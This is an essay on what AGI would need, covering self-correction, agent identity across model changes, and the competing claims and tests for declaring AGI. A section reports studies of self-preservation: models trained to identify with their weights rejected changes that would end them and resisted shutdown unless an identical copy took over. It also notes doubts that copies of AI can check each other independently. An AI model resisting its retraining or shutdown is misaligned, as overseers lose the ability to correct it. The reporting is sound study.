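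METR's November update gives further reason to doubt that current models can check work when quality is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can't tell a good argument from a bad one won't reliably detect when its own needs revising, and a harness that prompts it to look again can't give it the standard it lacks for judging arguments.

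Engineers can add much of an agent's ability to correct itself when a bank record, a failed program or a measurement exposes the error. They can also prompt a model to use an ability it already has, as they did with the word "Wait". When the only evidence of a mistake is that the work isn't good enough, the model has to rely on its own judgement to notice it, and better training has so far improved that judgement more than extra software has.

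For now, a person may be the best second checker for many jobs, because a person is less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as the agent. A bookkeeper may see at once that the agent misread a scanned invoice, while the agent catches the bookkeeper's arithmetic errors. Together they should leave fewer errors uncorrected than either would alone, but a system that is reliable only when a bookkeeper checks its work can't yet take over the bookkeeper's job.

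## Does AGI need a persistent identity?

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent promises a customer in March that it won't charge interest before July. In May the company replaces the agent's model with another developer's. The agent keeps its notes, instructions and e-mail account, and in June it writes to the customer again. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that can outlast their models, asks whether such an agent has migrated or died. The answer depends on what "the same agent" means.

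### Candidates for "the same AI"

| What the AI is | Is it the same AI in June as in March? |
|---|---|
| The weights | No. In March it was also the same AI that millions of other people were using. |
| One running copy on particular hardware | No, and it had probably changed many times a day already. |
| One model's part in one conversation | No. |
| A conversation, whichever models take part | Yes, if the new model takes over the old conversation. |
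| A character | Yes, if the new model behaves like the old one. |
| An agent with its own files and accounts | Yes. |

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we should identify the AI with the conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The weights are an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and produces very different behaviour in different contexts. A running copy is physical, but a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, while each chip handles several people's conversations at once. Identifying the AI with a single model in a single conversation avoids the hardware problem, but some services switch models partway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same AI.

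Chalmers therefore settles on what he calls a thread, a series of running copies in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. He considers this handover roughly a form of memory and compares it to the television series *Severance*, whose office workers have separate memories for work and home. On the psychological view of personal identity, which Chalmers favours, memory and character make someone the same person, so each worker would be two people sharing a body. He says only that people can interpret the behaviour of threads as if they had beliefs and desires, which is also true of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map. He doesn't claim that threads have minds.

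The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation. Many philosophers, including Derek Parfit, have held that people persist because their memories, beliefs and character carry over from one moment to the next. Birch argues that a transcript carries over too little for this. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model passes on much more than the transcript. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, processes the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 internal links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. They conclude that changing the model creates a new individual, even mid-conversation.

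Neither theory fits the bookkeeper's agent well, because it starts most days with an empty context window and a few notes. On a strict reading, the individual Beckmann and Butlin describe ends every evening. The thread Chalmers describes also breaks whenever the agent receives selected notes instead of the conversation.

A thread can also continue after the character the user was talking to has gone. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) gives the example of a user telling a model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code.

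In *The Pando Problem*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit distinguishes characters from models. The same weights could support a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud, and with enough training data a developer could probably move either character to another model. The title refers to Pando, a grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks growing from one root system. Someone cutting down trees can treat each trunk as a separate tree, while a geneticist may see a single organism. Kulveit thinks AIs can also be counted in more than one way, and that it is a mistake to assume they have the clear boundaries of a human individual.

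The customer with the promise has a practical reason to ask whether the agent survived the change of model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes an account of AI systems as artifacts that suits that purpose. On this account, a system stays the same as long as people can trust it to the same degree in the same situations, whatever hardware it runs on. Answering the customer therefore requires testing how the agent behaves.

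### Why long jobs might need a lasting identity

Some people think AGI is impossible without a lasting self. A user of OpenAI's forum who had spent many hours talking to a chatbot argues this in *Continuity, Identity, and Why Current AI Architectures May Preclude AGI*. The user assumes that AGI has to be self-aware, but the main definitions of AGI don't require this.

A better argument for persistent identity is that some work requires it. A promise is useful only if the agent keeps it even when doing so becomes inconvenient. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, went back on its decision to end staff discounts. Long projects also require an agent to remember the reasons for its decisions, since an agent that forgets why it accepted a payment plan may demand the full amount.

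Trust depends on past behaviour predicting future behaviour. A customer who has dealt with the same agent for six months knows roughly what to expect from it, but this knowledge may be useless after a change of model. People also want someone to answer for mistakes. Beckmann and Butlin note that we hold individuals responsible for their own actions, not those of others. If the agent charges interest in June after all, the customer will want an explanation, and the new model can only guess at the old one's reasons from its notes.

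None of this requires an inner self. A reliable record and an agent that acts on it are enough to keep the promise. Trust is harder to preserve, because the new model has to behave like the old one as well as have access to its record.

### How one agent stores its identity

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes Paul, an always-on personal assistant that a user talked to through the messaging service Discord. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents. The harness copied Paul's persona from files on the host computer into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the conversation. It kept the conversation history separately. At regular intervals, it also sent an automatic "heartbeat" message that prompted the agent to check whether anything needed doing.

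In February 2026 the agent answered an ordinary greeting by talking about Paul as someone else and denying that it could message its user on Discord. Fraile Navarro first suspected that too many heartbeats had gradually weakened the persona. The cause was that the harness supplied the persona when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a reconstruction, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history stayed intact. The missing 17,000 or so characters contained the persona, the heartbeat instructions and the Discord channel details.

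When the harness supplied the persona on every turn, none of 20 test sessions failed. When it didn't, 37 of 40 sessions failed after one or more heartbeats, and in 31 of them the agent treated Paul as a different person. Restoring the persona fixed all ten sessions in which Fraile Navarro tried it. The history alone was sometimes enough. In 20 sessions without the persona, the agent had just had a conversation full of personal detail instead of a heartbeat, and it never treated Paul as a different person.

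The fault can be hard to notice. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of the 18 agents that seemed to have recovered after the user corrected them answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had the persona throughout. It matters little if an assistant calls itself Claude but does the work properly, but some of these agents ignored the user because they thought the message was for Paul. A bookkeeping agent could ignore a customer's complaint in the same way.

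This case mostly supports the integration argument, because OpenClaw's developers later fixed the problem without changing the weights, by supplying the persona on every turn by default. It also shows how much Paul's identity depended on the harness, since without the persona text the model usually reverted to the persona from its training.

But an agent with the right text in its context window may not act on it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested three versions of GPT-5.6 with 16 invented identities, for 48 combinations. Each identity was described in a file that included a name, a mission, an order of values and a "parent" identity that it descended from. When asked directly, the agents named the parent in all 48 cases. When asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, they named it in only one. When the same four-sentence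 format explicitly asked for the parent, it appeared in seven of eight answers, so the agents could recall the parent but rarely mentioned it unless explicitly asked.

Their scores for behaviour matter more to the customer. On questions that required applying the stored values and habits to a decision, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 80% and the two weaker models between 56% and 66%. An AI model graded these answers, and a second one gave overall scores 12.5 points lower on the answers that both graded, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the gap between Sol and the others suggests that an identity file works better with a more capable model.

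### What survives a change of model

An agent's description of itself can drift even when the model stays the same. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) found that agents' self-descriptions became less similar to the original ones over time. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2,008 long conversations in which no model reliably kept up its assigned persona. *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation in which agents can rewrite their own profiles, warns that when an agent with a ruthless persona says something kind, this may reflect the model's training rather than the agent's experience.

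Kang and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to the example of the March promise. They gave three models from different developers the same persona, which treated rules as non-negotiable, and the same three memories of resisting pressure. In one memory, the agent had refused to skip a verification step for a manager. Each test had three parts:

1. The agent said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
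2. It made a decision in one of 12 regulated fields, often under pressure to break a rule.
3. It received pushback and decided again.

They also ran each model a second time with identical files, to see how much its behaviour varied by chance.

Over 5,760 runs, all three models said they would follow the rules, but they didn't follow them equally often. A company will therefore learn very little by asking a new agent whether it will honour the old one's commitments. Changing the model sometimes altered the agent's behaviour by more than chance would explain and sometimes made no measurable difference. The persona and memories made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two. However, the agents had invented memories and no real history with anyone, so the experiment tests whether a character carries over, not whether an agent keeps a particular promise.

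A real history can carry over more than facts. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had agents work through linked shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks, and changed the model partway through. They measured how far the new model's habits moved towards the old one's:

shift = (new model's value with the old model's history − its usual value) / (old model's usual value − new model's usual value)

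If the old model typically searches with ten words and the new one with four, and the new one uses seven after reading the old one's history, the shift is 3/6, or 0.5. A shift of 1 would mean the new model had fully adopted the old one's habit. When the larger of two Qwen models took over the shopping tasks from the smaller one, it mentioned checking its work and staying within budget almost as rarely as the smaller one did.

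Whether this is welcome depends on which model came first. The table shows the average percentage of remaining tasks that the new model completed.

| Change of model | Full history | History without the reasoning | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen to small Qwen | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| Small Qwen to large Qwen | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |

The small model did best with the large model's full history, presumably because it could copy good habits as well as look up facts. The large model did best with summaries, which kept many of the facts and removed most of the habits. Companies usually replace a model with a better one, so preserving the old agent's character as faithfully as possible may make the new agent worse at its job.

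A more formal record may help with the promise itself. Kang and colleagues describe a study by Goyal and Ray in which notes with fixed fields transferred reliably to an upgraded model. Compressed prose notes changed its accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the change. "No interest before 1 July" is therefore safer in a field of the customer's record than in a paragraph about a phone call.

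### The case against requiring identity

If a different agent did the invoices every day and all of them did the job well, the company would have no reason to complain. Chen and colleagues similarly say that intelligence doesn't require a sense of self. Firms already keep promises without depending on one individual. When a human bookkeeper leaves in May, the successor reads the file and honours the March promise, because it binds the firm. If the successor charges interest by mistake, the firm refunds it. This seems a good answer to most of the functional case, although it assumes that somebody at the firm makes sure the handover works and takes responsibility when it doesn't.

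A company could also copy its AI agent in April and give each copy half the customers, which it couldn't do with a person. Both copies would remember making the promise, and it's unclear which of them, if either, is the original. Parfit argued that a person who split in two could have everything that matters in survival without being identical to either successor. The company needs a rule about which copy may write to the customer, but it can set one without deciding which copy is the original.

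Copies do complicate accountability. Many safety plans have AI systems check or compete with one another, and Kulveit doubts that similar systems are separate enough for this. He compares it to making your hands fence with toothpicks, where a real fight is hard because you know too much about what each hand will do. Giving two copies different names and accounts wouldn't make them independent.

Persistence may also be a product choice. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to use "I" for different things: their weights, the current running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Training each version took only 1,200 short dialogues, none of which expressed a wish or a value. Hao and Ho then asked the models whether they would approve various changes to themselves.

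| What "I" refers to | Increase in rejecting a change that would end it | Says an identical copy "is me" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 points | 70% |
| Running process | 52 points | 0% |
| Model family | 27 points | 39% |
| Goal | 8 points | 80% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 83% |

Before this training, the models almost never said that an identical copy was them. Afterwards, the versions that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases if an identical copy would take over, but in only 18% if an unrelated model would. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and a model with real control over its own replacement might act differently.

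Developers have a reason to avoid giving agents some kinds of identity. An agent that identifies with its weights may keep its promises, but it may also object to being upgraded. Identifying with a goal looks safer, since the versions that did so became only slightly more likely to resist losing the goal and approved replacement by an identical copy 95% of the time. If developers leave out a strong sense of self for safety reasons, it would be odd to count its absence as a lack of intelligence.

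### Which definitions would be affected?

None of the four main definitions of AGI explicitly requires a persistent identity, so under most of them, whether AGI has arrived wouldn't depend on it. The older definition in Goertzel's book does require some self-understanding, but an agent can understand what it is today without being the same agent next year. Paul arguably lacked self-understanding when it mistook messages addressed to it for someone else's.

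The case for requiring a persistent identity is stronger under OpenAI's definition, because some customers pay for a relationship with a particular individual. A translation or a tax return is finished on delivery, but a therapist's patients might refuse a replacement who had read all the notes. Nobody seems to have measured how much work depends on such relationships. But the definition requires a system to outperform people only at "most" economically valuable work, so this work would have to make up about half the total to disqualify a system that was better at everything else.

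The robot student test depends on identity more directly, because earning a degree takes several years. If the developer replaced the robot's model in the second year, the university would have to decide whether the new model could keep the old one's grades.

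## Who could declare that AGI has arrived, and by what test?

Nobody has the authority to declare that AGI has arrived, and there are no agreed rules for deciding whether it has. People have tried to settle the question through public statements, a contract, lists of tests, a bet and forecasting questions. These attempts differ in who decides, how high a standard they set, and who gains from the answer.

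### Statements by executives

Jensen Huang twice declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived. In March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether AI could build a $1 billion company within five to 20 years, he answered, "I think it's now." According to Kahn, he then pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. His March claim was therefore about a lenient test that Fridman had made up and Huang had loosened.

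Huang offered no test with his second announcement. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would come online next. Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, so it stood to gain from OpenAI's growth as both a supplier and an investor.

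Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was right that Huang hadn't defined AGI, but there was some evidence. Astra had just scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, although ARC Prize had warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Without a definition, nobody can say how much such a score should count.

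Brockman was more careful. He ended his briefing for reporters on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era", but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". In a Stratechery interview before the launch, he had said that somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

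That leaves it to the public to decide whether AGI has arrived. A poll could test such a claim, but Brockman didn't cite one. An advertising campaign can also change people's opinions as easily as a better model can. OpenAI's official launch posts didn't use the term AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called for extreme caution and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

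Two Australian researchers criticised Brockman's claim in Information Age. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, discussed another of OpenAI's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, because Astra failed some of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. But the human testers failed some of them too, so a few trivial failures can't rule out AGI.

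Executives can also gain from playing down the term AGI, so their denials that it has arrived need as much scrutiny as their declarations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI was "not a super-useful term" and recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". According to the Substack writer enlightenedspectator, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the 2025 remark by calling such talk a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation.

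Forrester, a firm that sells research and advice to businesses, did define AGI when it made its own announcement. Its report, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, applies criteria that the firm had published in August 2025. To qualify, software must learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. The criteria divide AGI into four stages, and Forrester concludes that Astra has reached the first.

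Forrester published its criteria a year in advance, so it couldn't adjust them to fit Astra, which is an advantage over Huang's approach. But the first stage only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain" under close supervision, which wouldn't count as general under most other definitions. Forrester also has something to sell, and its post ends by inviting clients to book a session about what to do next.

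### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, declaring AGI could have had financial consequences. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Reports at the time said that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. The board could therefore end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, which gave Microsoft a reason to want AGI to arrive late.

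The companies changed the arrangement three times:

| Date | Who decided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | the board's judgement |
| 2023 (reported in 2024) | not reported | technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel of experts | the panel's judgement |
| April 2026 | nobody | none, because fixed dates replaced it |

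The technology publication The Information revealed the profit threshold, which Kahn describes as part of Microsoft's further $10 billion investment in 2023. The threshold protected Microsoft well because OpenAI was far from profitable. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion in revenue but used up $8 billion in cash, and it didn't expect to break even until 2030. But the threshold was a poor test of intelligence. Google's parent company earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and a brilliant AI that its developer gave away for free would never have qualified.

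Microsoft used a different standard in public. In March 2023, its researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, even though the model was nowhere near generating $100 billion in profits.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier, so less depended on the declaration than before.

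Of all the methods in this section, the panel was the most like a court, because OpenAI would have had to convince people outside the company, and a lot of money depended on their answer. However, the companies didn't announce what test the experts would use. Without an agreed definition of AGI, either company could have disputed the verdict.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the terms of their contract. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total limit. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Fixed dates are sensible contract terms because both sides can agree on whether they have passed.

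It also meant that when Brockman announced the "AGI era" in September, his words no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have wanted to know whether he was formally declaring AGI, and OpenAI's lawyers would probably have asked him to use a different phrase.

### Comparing Astra with older tests

A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, an organization of researchers in the field, checked the model against all the tests of general intelligence proposed since 1950. It did not declare whether AGI had arrived, but it found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, and that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

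The evidence in its comparison is uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench's business tasks. Nobody has tried Astra on some of the other proposed tests. For the Turing test, the table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

It does the same for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design. This seemed a demanding standard when researchers proposed it in 2001. But today's engineers can't fully explain much of what a neural network produces, so a model might pass because its workings are obscure, even if it isn't creative.

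Another test, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test, measures the share of ordinary human jobs a machine can do. It resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter but predates it by more than a decade. The Remote Labor Index provides a partial measure for freelance work.

The AGI Society has less financial interest in the answer than Nvidia or OpenAI, and its list helps prevent people from choosing only the tests that a favourite model passes. But the list has no rule for combining the results, so readers who disagree about whether coffee-making matters can draw opposite conclusions about AGI from the same table.

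### A bet on ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a rule in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both accept that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. In shortened form, the tasks are:

- **Four for ordinary adults.** Follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
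- **Two for experts.** Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **Four for the most capable people.** Write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

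They left out robotics, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. The systems that do the tasks need not be identical, but ten completely separate ones wouldn't count. The judges may allow some tailoring, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus risks only $2,000. On ordinary betting terms, Brundage should accept these odds only if he thinks his chance of winning, p, satisfies:

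2,000 × p > 20,000 × (1 − p), so p > 10/11, or about 91%

This exaggerates what he has at stake, because both men promised to donate their amounts whoever wins, and the result only determines who chooses the charity.

The bet is still open. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Shortly before Astra's release he wrote, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, that he would be surprised if it could do even five. gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as saying after the release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

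That count of zero now looks too low. Before the release, Marcus had quoted his colleague Ernest Davis, who thought that turning human proofs into computer-checkable ones was not close to being solved. Astra then did this for a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The bet sets a higher standard, success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but the task no longer seems far off.

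The Navier–Stokes proof is also a candidate for the discovery task. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether solving a famous problem shifts a paradigm. A stronger internal OpenAI model found the proof, so they would also have to decide whether to treat that model and Astra as separate systems. On the video-game task, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging, but "almost any new video game" covers far more than puzzles on a grid.

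Books and screenplays may be the hardest tasks to judge, since critics disagree about people's work too. If AI fails at both, it must succeed at all eight other tasks for Brundage to win.

Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write *A Definition of AGI* and then shifting the debate to these harder tasks. But Marcus agreed to the bet ten months before that paper came out, so he didn't invent the tasks after AI had passed an easier test. Forrester has a stronger complaint that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so failing the bet wouldn't show that AI falls short of an ordinary person.

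### Forecasting questions

Forecasting websites need criteria that strangers can apply years later, so their definitions are often the most exact. Metaculus, where people predict future events and earn points for accuracy, has two long-running questions about AGI. One asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other asks about the first general one. A single system has to meet all four conditions in its column:

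| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which judges actively try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and common sense | at least 90% on a robust test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, such as Winogrande | on MMLU, a set of exam questions, at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average |
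| Mathematics or programming | at least the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, on the first attempt |
| Acting in an environment | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | put together a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, using suitable robot hardware and written instructions |

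Both questions also require the system to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its answers on an exam, or report on its progress while it builds the car. This rules out a chatbot connected to a separate program that only plays Atari games.

The main results that the AGI Society cites for Astra wouldn't resolve either question, because they don't include a robot building a model car or a session of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Exact criteria can also depend on things other than ability. Current models do mathematics far beyond the SAT, but developers train them on huge amounts of text from the internet, so it would be very hard to show that the text contained fewer than ten SAT exams. The weaker question could therefore stay open because of a rule about training data, long after people stop doubting that AI can pass the exam. Metaculus's staff can use some judgement in such cases,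 and they have little to gain from either answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter test. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

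These dates contradict Huang and Brockman less than they seem to. OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform people at "most" valuable work, while this milestone requires it to beat nearly all professionals in every office job. A single occupation where AI lags could delay the date by decades. The panel also answered in April and May, before Astra came out. The medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century, so they leave out whatever chance the forecasters gave to it arriving later or never.

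Investors make forecasts too, and they lose money when they are wrong. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economists' view that expectations of explosive growth should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies want to borrow more to invest, so lenders can charge more. Roytburg's headline says the market "doesn't care" about Huang's announcement. But this tests expected growth rather than AGI, because investors could believe that AGI has arrived and still expect companies to take many years to make good use of it.

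### Would these methods notice missing memory or identity?

Suppose a developer announces a system that is as capable as a good professional for one working day but forgets everything overnight. Suppose also that it behaves like a different agent after every update. Most of these methods wouldn't reliably detect either problem:

| Method | Lasting memory | Persistent identity |
|---|---|---|
| Fridman's $1 billion company | only if the company needs it to reach that value | no |
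| "Most people's AGI threshold" | only if users mind | only if users mind |
| $100 billion in profits | only through lost sales | only through lost sales |
| Expert panel of October 2025 | only if the experts chose to test it | only if the experts chose to test it |
| Forrester's first stage | noticed, but not required | no |
| Robot student test | yes | probably |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | only within one task | no |
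| Metaculus's two questions | mostly no | no |
| Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | yes, where a job needs it | yes, where a job needs it |

Forrester acknowledges the gap most openly. It says Astra's learning "dies with the run" and that even this learning required a special harness, but it still considers the self-learning requirement just barely met. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system remembers through its weights or a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. Patel and Lambert disagree about whether a scratchpad is enough for that.

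Marcus and Brundage's tasks are good at exposing a lack of self-correction, since a single software bug or invented court case can mean failure. They require memory only for as long as a film, a game or a book takes. Metaculus's Atari condition tests learning, but the system could forget the game as soon as it had explored the last room. The requirement for a unified system comes closest to testing persistent identity, but one system could do all the tasks without remaining the same agent from one month to the next.

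The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is the hardest to meet without the missing pieces, because it covers every non-physical occupation. An agent with no lasting memory might do well at translation, but it would struggle to manage a client's affairs for years. The lack of a persistent identity would also be a handicap in jobs, such as therapy, that depend on a personal relationship.

Most tests are short because a model may be superseded before a long test ends. Finding out whether an agent improves over six months of handling invoices takes six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a six-month test that began at the September launch would still be running on a model OpenAI has already superseded.

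## Could the arrival of AGI be dated only in retrospect?

If a test can outlast the model it is meant to judge, people may be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect. Brockman expects people to date its arrival to about the time of Astra. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) calls this a historical claim and draws a comparison with the first smartphone, which began an era without having every feature of later phones. He describes Astra itself only as "proto-AGI".

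### Crossing a state line without noticing

Others think AGI came before Astra. In January 2026, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan argued in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that AGI had already arrived and that nobody will ever know exactly when. He compared this to driving into another state without noticing the sign. According to Windows Central, Sam Altman had similarly proposed on a podcast that people simply agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by".

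Sloan's argument rests on the word "general". Earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo did one thing extremely well, while GPT-3, in 2020, beat specialised models at a wide range of language tasks. He imagines showing the models of 2026 to the researchers who had just published the GPT-3 paper, and is sure they would call those models AGI. He also has a strategic reason for saying that AGI has arrived. Companies can keep asking for a bit more money and electricity as long as AGI is still in the future, but they have to explain what it is good for once everyone agrees that it is here.

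But GPT-3 had breadth without human-level ability, and AGI as most people use the term requires both. Morris and colleagues rated even the ChatGPT of 2023 one level below what they think most people mean by AGI. Sloan himself concedes that models lack the "eventual generality" of a diligent person, who can keep working at an unfamiliar problem until they solve it.

Sloan's comparison has a problem too. Surveyors have mapped the state line, so a driver who missed the sign can find out later where it was. If AGI had a line like that, researchers could rerun the old models whose weights developers had kept and look for the first one to cross it. His "never" makes more sense if nobody has drawn the line, but then it's unclear what the driver in his comparison has crossed.

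### A destination that blurs

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach to AGI with a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. "The Bay Area" is a precise enough destination from a thousand miles away, but it becomes too vague near the end of the drive, because the driver has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and no exact point on the road marks where the region begins.

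One commenter under *AGI is Here* said that "Which way is my house?" is a good question from across the city but useless in the front yard. Another borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't say when they entered it. The exact moment may not matter, but at some point they need to rope themselves together.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that there is a sharp test. People coined "AGI" as a contrast to narrow AI, so a system that fails at even one computer task a typical person can do is still narrow. The reply was that a system would fail at a few unimportant tasks and people would be tempted to call it AGI anyway. This is probably right about how people talk, but they can still apply the strict test.

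Irving's comparison also allows for a definite answer, since someone in the middle of San Francisco is in the Bay Area, however unclear its edges are. Part of the vagueness comes from people using "AGI" to mean different things. A system could learn new games as efficiently as people do, which is what Chollet cares about, and still do less than half of the work that people pay for. Asking about each definition separately removes that confusion, though each may still have unclear boundaries.

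### What a heap of sand has to do with it

Philosophers call words with blurry edges vague, and their standard example is a heap. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* sets out the paradox in three statements, roughly as follows:

1. Ten thousand grains make a heap.
2. Adding or removing one grain never changes whether something is a heap.
3. One grain is not a heap.

Each statement seems true, but they can't all be. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing 9,999 grains one at a time from a heap of 10,000 leaves a single grain that is still a heap. The same reasoning applies to AGI. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 wasn't AGI, and one more training example can't turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is. If that holds at every step, no amount of training could produce AGI.

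The usual solution is to reject the second statement, for one of two different reasons. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think that a sharp line exists but nobody knows where it is. In their view, one grain or one training example does make the difference, but nobody can tell which.

Others think there is no hidden answer to discover. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote in 1902 that some uncertainty exists because speakers' habits of language never settled the case, not because anyone is ignorant. On this view, more research on the sand wouldn't settle whether it is a heap.

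If there is a hidden line, AGI arrives on a particular day, though historians may be unable to identify it. This is close to Sloan's view. Irving's is closer to the alternative, in which there is no such line and AGI arrives over a period when "Is this AGI?" has no correct yes-or-no answer. Some cases are clear on both views. A pocket calculator isn't AGI, and a system that could learn any office job and do it for years as well as the people who do it now would be. A historian who can't name the day could therefore still give a year before which AGI had not arrived and a year by which it had.

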